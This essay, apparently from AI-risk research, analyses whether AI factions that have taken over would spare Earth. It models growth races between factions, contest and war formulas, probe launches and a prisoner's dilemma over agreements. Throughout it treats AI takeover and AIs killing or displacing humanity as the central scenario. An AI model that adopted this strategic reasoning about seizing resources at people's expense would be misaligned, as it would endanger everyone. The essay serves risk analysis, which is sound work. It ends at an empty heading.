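An AI faction may refuse to leave Earth alone even if it would lose very little by doing so. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. On the same scale, a month's delay would be a loss of less than $3 for a patient AI and $142 million for one with a discount rate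 of 1% a year (own calculations).

Yudkowsky's point holds whichever estimate of the loss is right. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. He would run out of money before funding three billion different $77 causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky also notes that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's bodies, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore supply that power without a large solar system.

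He doesn't expect trade to help either. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both continue to exist. For trade to help, people would have to produce more with their sunlight than the AI could. Similarly, once cars became common, it wasn't always profitable to feed horses enough to keep them alive.

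Christiano replies that if the AI loses so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, he says, and most societies would spend far more than that on the environment, on helping aliens or on respecting gods they don't believe in. The AI might also expect to trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens it meets later. But with so little to lose either way, a slight dislike of people, or a mild wish to turn Earth into a data centre, could be enough for the AI to kill them.

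Soares agrees that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version of us, and he counts that as death. Even if sparing Earth would take few resources, that wouldn't save anyone if the AI preferred to use them on a replacement.

### A small share or a small amount

A commenter on Redwood Research's post raised a different problem, which is that caring slightly about people doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't fill 1% of the pantry with apples, but buys only peaches unless they want variety. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe is still many galaxies, and an AI might have something it would much rather do with them.

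In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that the relative loss is what matters when galaxies slip out of reach. That is true for someone comparing two ways of using the whole universe, but an AI deciding whether to save humanity may compare the stars it would lose with a fixed value that it places on people. Suppose it can reach N stars, and sparing Earth delays it by D years. If it values humanity as much as V stars, it accepts the delay only if

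V > N · D / 5,000,000,000

If the AI is instead willing to spend a fixed share s of whatever it has, the condition is s > D / 5,000,000,000, and the size of the universe no longer matters.

An example from another commenter on Greenblatt's post shows how different the two conditions are. An AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. The commenter thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, because the eight billion points it would lose by killing everyone is much more than the solar system is worth to it and much less than everything it could reach.

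But eight billion points is worth only eight million stars. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at between 10²¹ and 10²³. Even at the lower figure, the AI would lose that many stars in 21 minutes of delay. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as about two stars (own calculations). For this kind of AI, a larger universe makes sparing Earth less attractive, because each month of delay means losing more stars.

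Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however much that turns out to be. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The first commenter agreed that humans often behave like this but thought it a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Another critic called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how large a quantity is, because that habit would damage many of its other abilities.

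Greenblatt's example seems right about people. Someone may refuse to kill for a galaxy even if they understand how big a galaxy is. But the example shows only that minds can have such limits, and gives little reason to expect them in an AI that has already taken over. The small size of the loss helps humans if the AI has a rule against killing or sets aside a share of its wealth. If it only adds up the value of stars and people, a loss of one billionth may still be far more than it would accept to spare them.

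Even an AI that was willing to accept the delay might not get around to sparing Earth. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work, because each one takes some effort to organise. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage this better. John Clark Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate the delay at all. He argues that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into something like hallucination, psychosis or a malicious persona. An AI in that state could destroy humanity even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

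## How to tell whether a delay changes the balance between rivals

If every AI faction were delayed by a few days, together they would lose almost nothing, but a faction that got a few days ahead of the others could end up with a much larger share of what they were competing for. Christiano makes this point in the comment where he estimates a month's delay. He thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A faction fighting an equal might have to grow as fast as it could, or take what people need to live, even if it had nothing against them.

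Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, makes a similar exception, with two conditions. He says a slight wish to keep humans alive might not be enough if several AIs were competing in a huge industrial race and couldn't coordinate, and if keeping humans alive would also take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. He puts the chance that something defeats this wish at around 20%, counting impatience and plain mistakes as well as races. He adds that if only some AIs want rapid growth, a race will still happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

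We can calculate whether a faction would lose much by leaving Earth alone. The answer depends on how the factions grow, because the same delay can leave a faction almost level with its rival or far behind it.

### When both factions double at the same pace

Suppose two factions have equal capacity, which doubles every T days, and one of them loses 30 days of growth. From then on, it has 2^(−30/T) of its rival's capacity. The table compares this with a faction that loses 1% of its capacity instead (own calculations).

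| Doubling time | Capacity after a 30-day delay, compared with the rival's | Share of the two factions' total after a 30-day delay | Share of the total after losing 1% of capacity | Delay caused by losing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 94% | 48.6% | 49.7% | 5.3 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 33% | 49.7% | 10 hours |
| 7 days | 5% | 5% | 49.7% | 2.4 hours |

Faster doubling shortens the delay from a loss of resources, because the faction replaces what it lost sooner, but the faction's share of the total stays the same. If the delay instead lasts a fixed amount of time, faster doubling makes it much more harmful, because the rival doubles more times during it.

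Sparing Earth can cause either kind of delay. Feeding and sheltering everyone would take about 1.3% of the power of an industry that covered all the land, which leaves the faction with 49.7% of the two factions' combined capacity at any doubling time. If the faction instead stops at 100 TW, and neither faction can grow in space until the rival has filled the land, it ends up with a sixtieth of its rival's capacity, or 1.6% of the total, again at any doubling time.

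Travel times, by contrast, don't shrink just because factories double faster. If only one faction has to wait for a three-day trip to the Moon, it ends up with 49.9% of the total at yearly doubling, 48% at monthly doubling and 43% at weekly doubling (own calculations). The time people need to move into shelters would work the same way.

Combining Christiano's one-month delay with weekly doubling would misrepresent his view, since he thinks very fast progress would shorten the delay to hours or days. But a short delay during fast growth can set a faction back as much as a much longer delay during slow growth. A faction that loses one day at weekly doubling has 91% of its rival's capacity, the same as if it had lost 52 days at yearly doubling (own calculation).

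If two rivals grow at the same exponential rate, the leader's relative lead stays the same. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson points out that American output is about eight times Britain's, and would remain so while both countries grew at the same rate.

Having more rivals doesn't make a month's delay much worse. If five equal factions double every year and one of them loses 30 days, its share of the total falls from 20% to 19.1%, and each of the others rises to 20.2% (own calculation). By Greenblatt's test, that loss is hardly a substantial fraction of anyone's resources. Losing half or more of one's strength relative to a rival clearly meets the test, and a month's delay causes a loss that large once industry doubles every month or faster.

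### When one faction grows more slowly

A lower growth rate does more lasting damage than a late start, because a late start loses a fixed number of doublings, while a lower growth rate loses more every year. In Binder's example of two equal countries, one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. If the country that reinvests half starts two years early, it is 2.2 times its starting size when the other begins. The late starter still catches up within two years, and ten years after it began it is about 25 times as large as the other (own calculations, from growth rates of 0.8 and 0.4 per year).

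Ordinary consumption could therefore put a faction much further behind than sparing Earth's sunlight would. *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a case where an economy balances spending now against growth later, as economists often assume people do. It grows by 0.32 per year, compared with 0.59 if it reinvested everything. A rival that started at the same size and reinvested everything would be about four times as large after five years and fifteen times as large after ten (own calculation). Firms and countries would face this pressure to reinvest long before any AI took over, and Binder expects those who control the machines to reinvest most of the machines' output to stay competitive.

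An AI faction that wants to support people can avoid most of this loss by giving them a fixed amount of power instead of a fixed share of its output. Suppose the faction and its rival each have 6,000 TW, and the faction permanently sets aside 80 TW for food and shelter. The other 5,920 TW keeps doubling, so the faction's growing industry stays at 98.7% of the size of its rival's. If the faction instead gives people 1.3% of everything it produces, however large it becomes, its growth rate is 1.3% lower. It then has 91% of its rival's capacity after ten doublings, and 72% after the 36 doublings from 6,000 TW to the Sun's whole output (own calculations).

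So a promise to keep everyone alive sets a faction back much less in a race than a promise to share the proceeds, unless the share is as tiny as the ones Greenblatt has in mind. Giving away a billionth of all output would leave a faction about one part in 40 million behind after 36 doublings (own calculation).

Slower growth also does limited damage if it is temporary. Suppose industry takes 10% longer to double on the Moon than on Earth, and a restrained faction has to grow on the Moon while its rival makes its last 5.9 doublings on Earth. By the end of that period, the restrained faction has 69% of the capacity it would otherwise have had (own calculation). If both factions then grow in space under the same conditions, the relative gap stops widening.

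A very large head start can also matter if the others are hardly growing. Davidson imagines an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion after nine months, before its rivals have AI as good. With yearly doubling, this takes nine years, which gives everyone else plenty of time to catch up. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling straight after AI reaches human level, though he now finds it more plausible for the much more capable AI that might follow.

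### When growth keeps speeding up

In Binder's basic calculation, technology stays the same and industry doubles at a steady pace. Davidson expects growth to speed up instead. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output, and the larger economy also develops new technology faster. He illustrates the result with a formula in which Y is output, Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant:

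Y = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(k·Y0), and output becomes infinite. No real economy could get that far, but the endpoint is useful for measuring a lag. If τ is the time left until the endpoint, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(k·τ)

Halving the time left doubles the output, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower on the same path with a lag of δ has τ + δ left when the leader has τ, and produces 1/(k·(τ + δ)). Dividing the follower's output by the leader's gives

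(follower's output) / (leader's output) = τ / (τ + δ)

The table shows what happens to a follower that is 30 days behind (own calculations).

| Time left for the leader | Leader's next doubling takes | Follower's output, compared with the leader's | Follower's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 96% | 49% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 67% | 40% |
| 14 days | 7 days | 32% | 24% |
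| 2 days | 1 day | 6% | 6% |

The follower is 30 days behind in every row. Its position gets worse only because the leader grows more and more in 30 days.

A loss of resources does no further damage under steady growth, but in this formula it too becomes more serious, because a smaller economy also grows at a lower percentage rate. A faction that starts with 1% less output than its rival takes 1% longer to reach the endpoint, which is a lag of about a week if the rival's first doubling takes a year. By the time the rival's next doubling takes only seven days, the faction has 66% of the rival's output. But if the faction loses the same 1% when it is 14 days from the endpoint, the lag is only about three and a half hours (own calculations). With accelerating growth, restraint therefore sets a faction back most when its industry is young and on Earth, which is also when sparing Earth takes the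 largest share of its resources.

Under this formula, doubling times shrink very quickly. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes less than a week. The learning curves considered earlier needed 38 doublings to get there when each saved 10%, and 18 when each saved 20%. Slower acceleration postpones the danger but doesn't narrow the gap once growth is fast. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, a follower with a 30-day lag has 57% of the leader's output when the next doubling takes 30 days, and 15% when it takes seven days (own calculations). Both figures are lower than in the table because, with slower acceleration, the leader has been growing quickly for longer.

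Eventually growth has to stop speeding up. Suppose no industry can double in less than two weeks, roughly Binder's estimate for a power system built from thin solar panels. Once both factions have reached that speed, the one that lags by 30 days has 2^(−30/14), or 23%, of the other's capacity, and that percentage stops falling (own calculation). The final gap, in doublings, is the lag divided by the fastest doubling time that both factions reach. It doesn't depend on how they reached that speed, as long as the lag stays the same.

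If the leader then runs out of resources or reaches the limits of technology, the follower catches up. Forethought makes an exception for a leader that has used its temporary advantage to take resources in space that everyone else needed.

### Trade and copied technology

Davidson's formula treats each economy as if it were alone in the world. One objection he considers is that countries trade. When they trade heavily, the growth of each depends on the output of the whole group, so a country can outgrow the rest only if it produces more than half of the total. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output today, so if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. But Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that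 a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

By the same reasoning, trade could help factions that want to spare Earth. If four out of five equal factions trade freely, they have 80% of the capacity, and by Davidson's formula they reach the endpoint in a quarter of the time the fifth would need alone. They could give up three quarters of their capacity at the start and still match the fifth (own calculations). This depends on the four rivals trusting one another enough to trade as a single economy during a race.

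Breaking off trade would hurt both sides, since no country today can make advanced chips without suppliers abroad. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The larger side would still be larger, and regaining the lost output would take only 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months if industry still doubled yearly (own calculation). A country might accept that loss in return for lasting economic dominance, so Davidson doesn't find the harm a convincing objection.

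Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, but a follower can take a chip or robot apart, or train its own AI on the answers the leader's AI gives customers. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States partly by adopting existing technology. After AI can do all mental work, most of the world's factories will still be outside the leading country, and companies there will want to sell their AI's services to them. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He says he is least sure about this part of the argument.

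One reply is that copying may not speed up along with everything else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that leaks and spying would speed up much less, because they would still depend on human employees and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb. Kokotajlo thinks a lead of four months to three years might let one project dominate the world at this faster pace.

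The reply is weaker when both sides are superintelligences. An AI that can invent a machine from scratch can presumably work out how a rival's machine was made, especially since it already knows the machine can be built. But it still has to build the factories. If a new kind of factory takes two months to build and industry doubles every month, a follower that copies the design on the day the leader starts production will start its own production two doublings later (own illustration).

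Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 90 ideas that nobody else has, and others find 30 ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months ahead (own illustration).

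He compares two factions that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

Whether a shorter lead helps the follower depends on how much the doubling time also falls. If a lead shrinks from ten months to one month and the doubling time also falls to a tenth of what it was, the lead is still the same number of doublings, so the follower has the same fraction of the leader's capacity as before (own illustration). Sharing technology can therefore stop a gap from widening without closing it. To catch up, the follower has to grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did.

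Copying also helps less as the follower gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race in AI capability (not industry) between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops completely, the follower takes twelve months to catch up instead of six, because there is less and less left to copy. A follower with as much computing power as the leader does much more of its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, but the pattern is plausible for factories too. If a faction pauses to spare Earth, a rival that mostly copies takes longer to catch up than the length of the faction's lead, while a rival that can invent for itself takes less time.

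*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, presents a model that includes both copying and advantages that reinforce themselves. One group of countries gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months over another. The model then tracks, over 20 years, the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use AI, and in computer hardware. Better technology can lead to wider use, which teaches developers how to improve it further, and the extra income can pay for more hardware. Copying counteracts these effects.

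The gap tended to close in 20 to 24% of Sytsma's simulations, whether the head start was three months or two years. Longer head starts mainly made the gaps larger. When investment could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of simulations with a three-month head start and 62% of those with a two-year head start. Where the gap grew but never became that large, the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. So the length of a delay predicted whether a gap would last less well than the strength of the forces acting on the gap.

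These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the number that controls whether better technology speeds up its own improvement. Sytsma drew that number uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50 per year, so it was positive in about five eighths of all the simulations (own calculation). It was positive in 96% of those where the gap reached a hundredfold.

That number also determines the long-term effect of a small delay. If capacity doubles every year, a month's delay creates a 6% lead in capacity. Suppose one rival has a lead of the same size in technology, and no other force in the model applies. Over 20 years, a value of −0.15 would shrink that lead to 0.3%, a value of 0.1 would increase it to about 50%, and a value of 0.25 would put the leader thousands of times ahead (own calculations). Nobody knows which value would apply to rival superintelligences.

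A follower in Sytsma's model can fight back, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and supplies. When the follower waited until the leader had five times its income, a medium-strength response prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6% of the cases where technology sped up its own improvement, compared with 68% of the other cases.

### The chance that a delay changes who is ahead

Two factions are unlikely to be exactly level when one of them decides to spare Earth. The delay changes which one leads only if the restrained faction is ahead by less than the length of the delay. If it is further ahead, it keeps its lead, and if it is already behind, it stays behind.

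To estimate how often that happens, suppose that the faction's lead, measured in doublings, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The two factions are then equally likely to be ahead. If the curve has a standard deviation of s doublings, about two thirds of all leads, in either direction, are smaller than s. The chance that the faction starts ahead and ends up behind is

P = Φ(d/s) − 1/2

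where d is the delay in doublings and Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For small delays, P is roughly 0.4 · d/s. The table uses a spread of one doubling (own calculations).

| Delay in doublings | Example | Chance that the order changes | Chance of being ahead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Leaving Earth's mass alone when all eight planets are usable | 0.1% | 49.9% |
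| 0.08 | A month, if industry doubles every year | 3% | 47% |
| 1 | Leaving Earth's mass alone when only the four rocky planets are usable | 34% | 16% |

These chances cover all races, including the half in which the restrained faction started behind. If it started ahead, it loses its lead in 0.2%, 6% and 68% of cases respectively.

The middle row shows that a delay matters more when the leading faction takes everything than when the factions share the total. If each gets a share in proportion to its capacity, a month's delay reduces an evenly matched faction's share from 50% to 48.6%. If the leader takes everything, the same delay reduces the delayed faction's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. That loss is more than twice as large, but still small. A delay of one doubling would leave the faction with a third of the total in the first kind of contest and a one-in-six chance of winning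 the second.

The spread of one doubling is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If rivals are usually within a tenth of a doubling of each other, the same three delays change the order in about 1%, 29% and 50% of races. If the spread is three doublings, the figures fall to 0.04%, 1% and 13% (own calculations).

There is little evidence about how large such leads would be. Kokotajlo thinks a gap of about a year between the best and second-best project is normal in technology today, but this is weak evidence about factories run by superintelligences. If leads are fixed in calendar time, industry's doubling time doesn't affect the result, because it affects the lead and the delay equally. A month's delay then changes the order in 3% of races when the spread is a year, 7% when it is six months and 34% when it is a month (own calculations).

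The calculation also assumes that the faction spares Earth however close the race is. A faction that could see its rival's progress might spare Earth except in close races. That would prevent many of the reversals, but people's safety would then depend on the race not being close. Since factions have good reason to hide their strength, each might have to guess how far ahead it was.

More factions make close races more common. If ten factions draw their starting positions from the same bell curve, the average gap between first and second place is a little under half as wide as with two factions (own calculation). A delay that rarely matters between two rivals could therefore make the leader of a larger group lose its place more often.

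Finally, the order stays the same after the delay only if both factions keep growing at the same pace. If factions double in size about once a year, one that is a month behind but grows 1% faster than its rival catches up after about eight doublings (own calculation). The table is therefore better suited to a short race than a long one, where small differences in growth have time to outweigh the delay.

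## When a small lead could take everything, and whether rivals can agree

If two otherwise equal factions double their capacity every year and one is delayed by a month, it will have 94% of the other's capacity. This gap hardly matters if they divide the solar system in proportion to their strength, but if they fight a war that the stronger side always wins, the delayed faction gets nothing. Most contests probably fall between these two cases.

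### How strongly strength decides

Economists who study contests often use a simple formula. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first side's result is

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that p can be a side's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize. The number m measures how much strength affects the outcome. When m is 1, each side's p is proportional to its strength. As m rises, the stronger side does better, and at infinite m it always wins.

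A faction that is d doublings behind has 2^(−d) of its rival's strength, so the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 2^(m·d))

Only the product of m and d matters. A month's delay in a contest with m = 20 does as much harm as a 20-month delay in one with m = 1. The table shows the delayed faction's share or chance of winning (own calculations).

| Delay in doublings | Example | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
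| 0.003 | Leaving Earth's mass alone when all eight planets are usable | 49.9% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| 0.08 | A month, if industry doubles every year | 49% | 47% | 24% |
| 1 | Leaving Earth's mass alone when only the four rocky planets are usable | 33% | 20% | One in a million |
| 5.9 | The worst case for a limit of 100 TW on Earth | 1.6% | 0.03% | Practically none |

Whether an m of 20 is realistic depends on luck. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that m reflects how much luck matters. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For certain kinds of randomness, this produces exactly the formula above, with a high m when luck matters little. If luck typically shifts the balance between the two sides by s doublings, m is roughly 2.3/s. With an m of 2, luck can easily double one side's relative strength, while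 with an m of 20 it typically changes the balance by only about 8% (own calculations). A war fought with weapons that nobody has used before sounds closer to an m of 2, but superintelligences might plan so well that they leave little to chance.

More rivals make a high m worse for a faction that falls behind. If five equal factions each double yearly and one loses a month, its chance of winning falls from 20% to 19% when m is 1, and to 7% when m is 20 (own calculation).

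Hirshleifer's main complaint about the formula is that a side that commits nothing to the contest loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He proposes an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths, y − x, instead of their ratio:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k·(y − x)))

where k plays the part of m. He thinks this version suits conflicts where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. The solar system has plenty of refuges. But the formula behaves strangely when both sides grow. A faction that is a month behind and starts with a 48.6% chance would have a 14% chance after five more doublings and almost none after ten, because the gap in tons keeps growing (own calculation, with k fixed). A lead of a thousand machines would matter as much between factions with a billion machines each as between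 factions with two thousand. The ratio is a better guide for industries that double many times.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x

Here a and b measure how effective each unit is on side x and side y. Throughout the battle, a·x² − b·y² stays constant. The side with the larger term wins, so a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. An army half the size of its enemy needs units four times as effective to match it.

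If the units are equally good, a side that starts with y units against a smaller force of x finishes the battle with √(y² − x²) units. A faction with 6% more units than its rival would destroy the rival's entire force and keep 33% of its own, a very one-sided result for such a small lead. A faction with twice as many units would keep 87% (own calculations).

Lanchester's equations don't include luck, so the stronger side is certain to win. Hirshleifer therefore treats them as the limit in which m is infinite, not as a case where m is 2, despite the square in the law.

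Real battles rarely meet Lanchester's conditions. If units can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow pass, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the larger side keeps only its surplus. A smaller faction can also win by fighting parts of the rival's force separately. If the rival splits into two equal halves and a faction with 94% of the rival's total meets them one after the other, the smaller faction wins both battles and keeps about two thirds of its units (own calculation). Units that were 12% better would also cancel the rival's lead. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of the Second World War, where an extra unit helped most when the two sides were nearly equal. The peak was slightly away from exact equality, which Dupuy attributed to better German units.

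The law also leaves out factories. If industry doubles every week, what each side builds during a two-month war far exceeds what it had at the start, so the outcome depends on which side can protect its industry.

### Claiming the solar system

Writing for Forethought, Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. He says you might expect it to win only 60% of them, especially if the other countries realise that it will otherwise become strong enough to dominate them. But the leading country might gain something by moving first, or convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty.

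An m of about 5.4 would turn 60% into 90%, and an m of about 11 would turn it into 99%. With an m of 5.4, a faction that started level with its rival and lost a month at yearly doubling would still get 42% of the solar system (own calculations). So a contest could be unequal enough to settle Davidson's question in the leader's favour while a month's delay remained far from decisive.

Fast growth alone doesn't raise m. Suppose each faction claims asteroids in proportion to the size of its industry. Both industries keep doubling, so about half of all claims happen during the last doubling, and the factions end up with 51.4% and 48.6%. To get a larger share, the leader has to stop the follower from claiming asteroids.

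A faction with a small lead could try to control a place that everyone needs. Mercury would be such a place if it were the only good source of material near the Sun, though Sandberg thinks the largest asteroids could supply a swarm of light collectors. Sunlight is hard to claim by arriving first, because collectors close to the Sun shade everything farther out. A latecomer could take an earlier faction's light by building closer to the Sun. Each faction could keep moving inward until its collectors were too hot to work. The one with more heat-resistant materials would then have the advantage, unless the other was willing to attack.

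Alliances could matter much more than a month's delay. If three factions with 40%, 30% and 30% of all capacity compete separately in a contest with an m of 20, the largest has a 99.4% chance of winning. If the two smaller ones combine, its chance falls to 0.03% (own calculations). A faction that spares Earth but has a reliable ally is therefore in a far better position than one that uses the whole planet without an ally.

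### War between factions

Davidson quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That requires much more than being ahead. For a 99% chance of victory, a faction needs a lead of 6.6/m doublings, which is 6.6 doublings when m is 1, 3.3 when m is 2 and a third of a doubling when m is 20 (own calculations). At yearly doubling, a month's delay would give the rival too small a lead in all three cases. A restrained faction that fell 5.9 doublings behind would give its rival a decisive advantage if m were 2 or more, and would come very close to giving it one if m were 1.

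Defenders often have an edge because they can prepare their positions and don't have to carry everything to the battle. Suppose, for illustration, that each defending unit is worth three attackers. By Lanchester's law, an attacker then needs √3, or 1.73, times as many units to win. A faction that spares Earth can therefore fall 0.79 doublings behind before its rival can conquer it. That is a lag of more than nine months at yearly doubling, 24 days at monthly doubling and five and a half days at weekly doubling (own calculations). A month's delay would be safe in the first case but would let the rival conquer the faction in the other two. Giving up 1.3% of the power of a land-covering industry, which would be enough to feed and shelter everyone, would be safe in all three.

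Surprise has the opposite effect. If forces double every year, a faction that is a month behind can draw level by destroying 6% of its rival's forces. Destroying half of them is worth a year's growth. A RAND report on space warfare notes that some people use "first move" to mean the first attack, while others use it to mean decisions about what to acquire. A faction that spares Earth builds its weapons later, but it can still be the first to use them. Where surprise attacks work this well, each faction has a reason to strike first, and a lead of a few percent gives little protection.

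A faction that protects people also gives its enemies something to threaten. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, mentions threats as one reason an AI might kill people, though he thinks such motives are unlikely. A rival could attack shelters or farmland to force concessions, and the faction would have to use more resources to defend them. That could easily be a bigger loss than the sunlight and land it gave up.

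### The first launch to other stars

A faction that can't win the solar system outright might try to reach everywhere else first. The six hours in the title of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper are how long a complete Dyson swarm would need to power the launch of probes to every galaxy they could reach. In this version, about 1.5 billion probes leave at 80% of the speed of light, two for each galaxy. Each weighs 15 tons, nearly all of it fusion rocket for slowing down on arrival. The cargo is a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself.

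Getting the probes up to speed takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the collectors turn a third of that into usable power, and the launchers turn half of that power into motion. That leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, so the launch takes about six hours.

Giving up the light that falls on Earth would lengthen the launch by ten microseconds. Leaving a moving gap for that light in a swarm at Mercury's distance would add a third of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg also examine a 500-ton replicator, which they consider a reasonable upper limit. Its launch would take 11,400 years, and giving up Earth's light would add less than three minutes (own calculations).

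So the sunlight makes no difference, but a faction that finishes its swarm a month late may launch a month late. It could launch before the swarm was complete, but with 1% of a full swarm, the launch would use all its power for 25 days (own calculation). The faction couldn't use that power to build more collectors, so launching early would set back its industry at home by nearly a month.

A month's head start won't last long if the later probes are faster. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would overtake one that left a month earlier at 80% after a third of a light year, and the nearest star is more than four light years away. On the much longer journey to Andromeda, a month's lead disappears if the later probe is faster by one part in 30 million (own calculations, ignoring the expansion of space).

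Speed also determines how far the probes can go. In Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, probes at 50% of the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, while probes at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. But faster probes are harder to stop. Slowing a 30-gram replicator from 99% of the speed of light would take more than a billion tons of fusion rocket, or about three kilograms of antimatter rocket. A faction that spent an extra month developing a better way to slow its probes would gain far more than one that left a month sooner.

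A faction that launches a month before a rival with the same engines will reach every galaxy a month earlier only if all the probes travel at almost exactly the same speed. If speeds vary by one part in a million, arrival times at Andromeda vary by about two and a half years, and the faction that launched first gets there first only 51% of the time (own calculation). A month's lead is therefore much more useful for nearby stars than for distant galaxies.

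Arriving first helps only if the early probe can defend what it has taken. In a month, a 30-gram replicator grows into 32,000 tons of industry if it doubles daily, but only to 32 grams if it doubles yearly. The latecomer can use its own probes as weapons by not slowing them down, since 30 grams at 99% of the speed of light hits with the energy of about four megatons of TNT (own calculations). A defender with 32 grams of equipment in one place would be unlikely to survive that. One with factories spread around a star might survive, and it would have the star's energy nearby, while the attacker would be aiming from millions of light years away with information millions of years old.

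### If every faction spares Earth

Two equal factions that both accept the same month's delay are still equal afterward, whatever m is. Together they lose only a tiny share of everything they could have reached. If one of them cares about people and the other doesn't, the first could easily compensate the second for its loss.

The same rule can affect factions differently. Suppose two factions agree to stop at 100 TW on Earth when one already has 1 TW of industry in space and the other has 0.1 TW. Unless the second can quickly send more equipment, it is now 3.3 doublings behind in space, where all further growth will happen (own calculation). A faction with a good base on the Moon might therefore favour strict limits on Earth to preserve its lead, rather than out of concern for people.

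Even a fair agreement leaves each side tempted to cheat. The table gives an example with a one-month delay, yearly doubling and m = 2. One point is 1% of the prize, and each faction values a livable Earth at one extra point. Earth stays livable only if both spare it. Each cell lists faction A's points first and faction B's second (own calculations, rounded).

| | B spares Earth | B uses Earth |
|---|---|---|
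| A spares Earth | 51, 51 | 47, 53 |
| A uses Earth | 53, 47 | 50, 50 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by using Earth, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore use it and get 50 points each, although each would have got 51 if neither had used it.

If each faction valued Earth at more than three points, it would keep the agreement if it were sure the other would too. If it were unsure, sparing Earth would make sense only when the chance that the other side also spares it is at least g/v, where v is the value of a living Earth and g is the gain from being the only one to cheat. With g at 3 points and v at 5, that chance has to be at least 60%. When m is 20, the gain from cheating rises to 26 points, so Earth would have to be worth more than a quarter of the whole prize for a faction to keep the agreement (own calculations).

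The slight caring that Greenblatt has in mind, perhaps enough for an AI to give up a billionth of its resources, is far too weak to sustain such an agreement without enforcement.

### What an agreement needs

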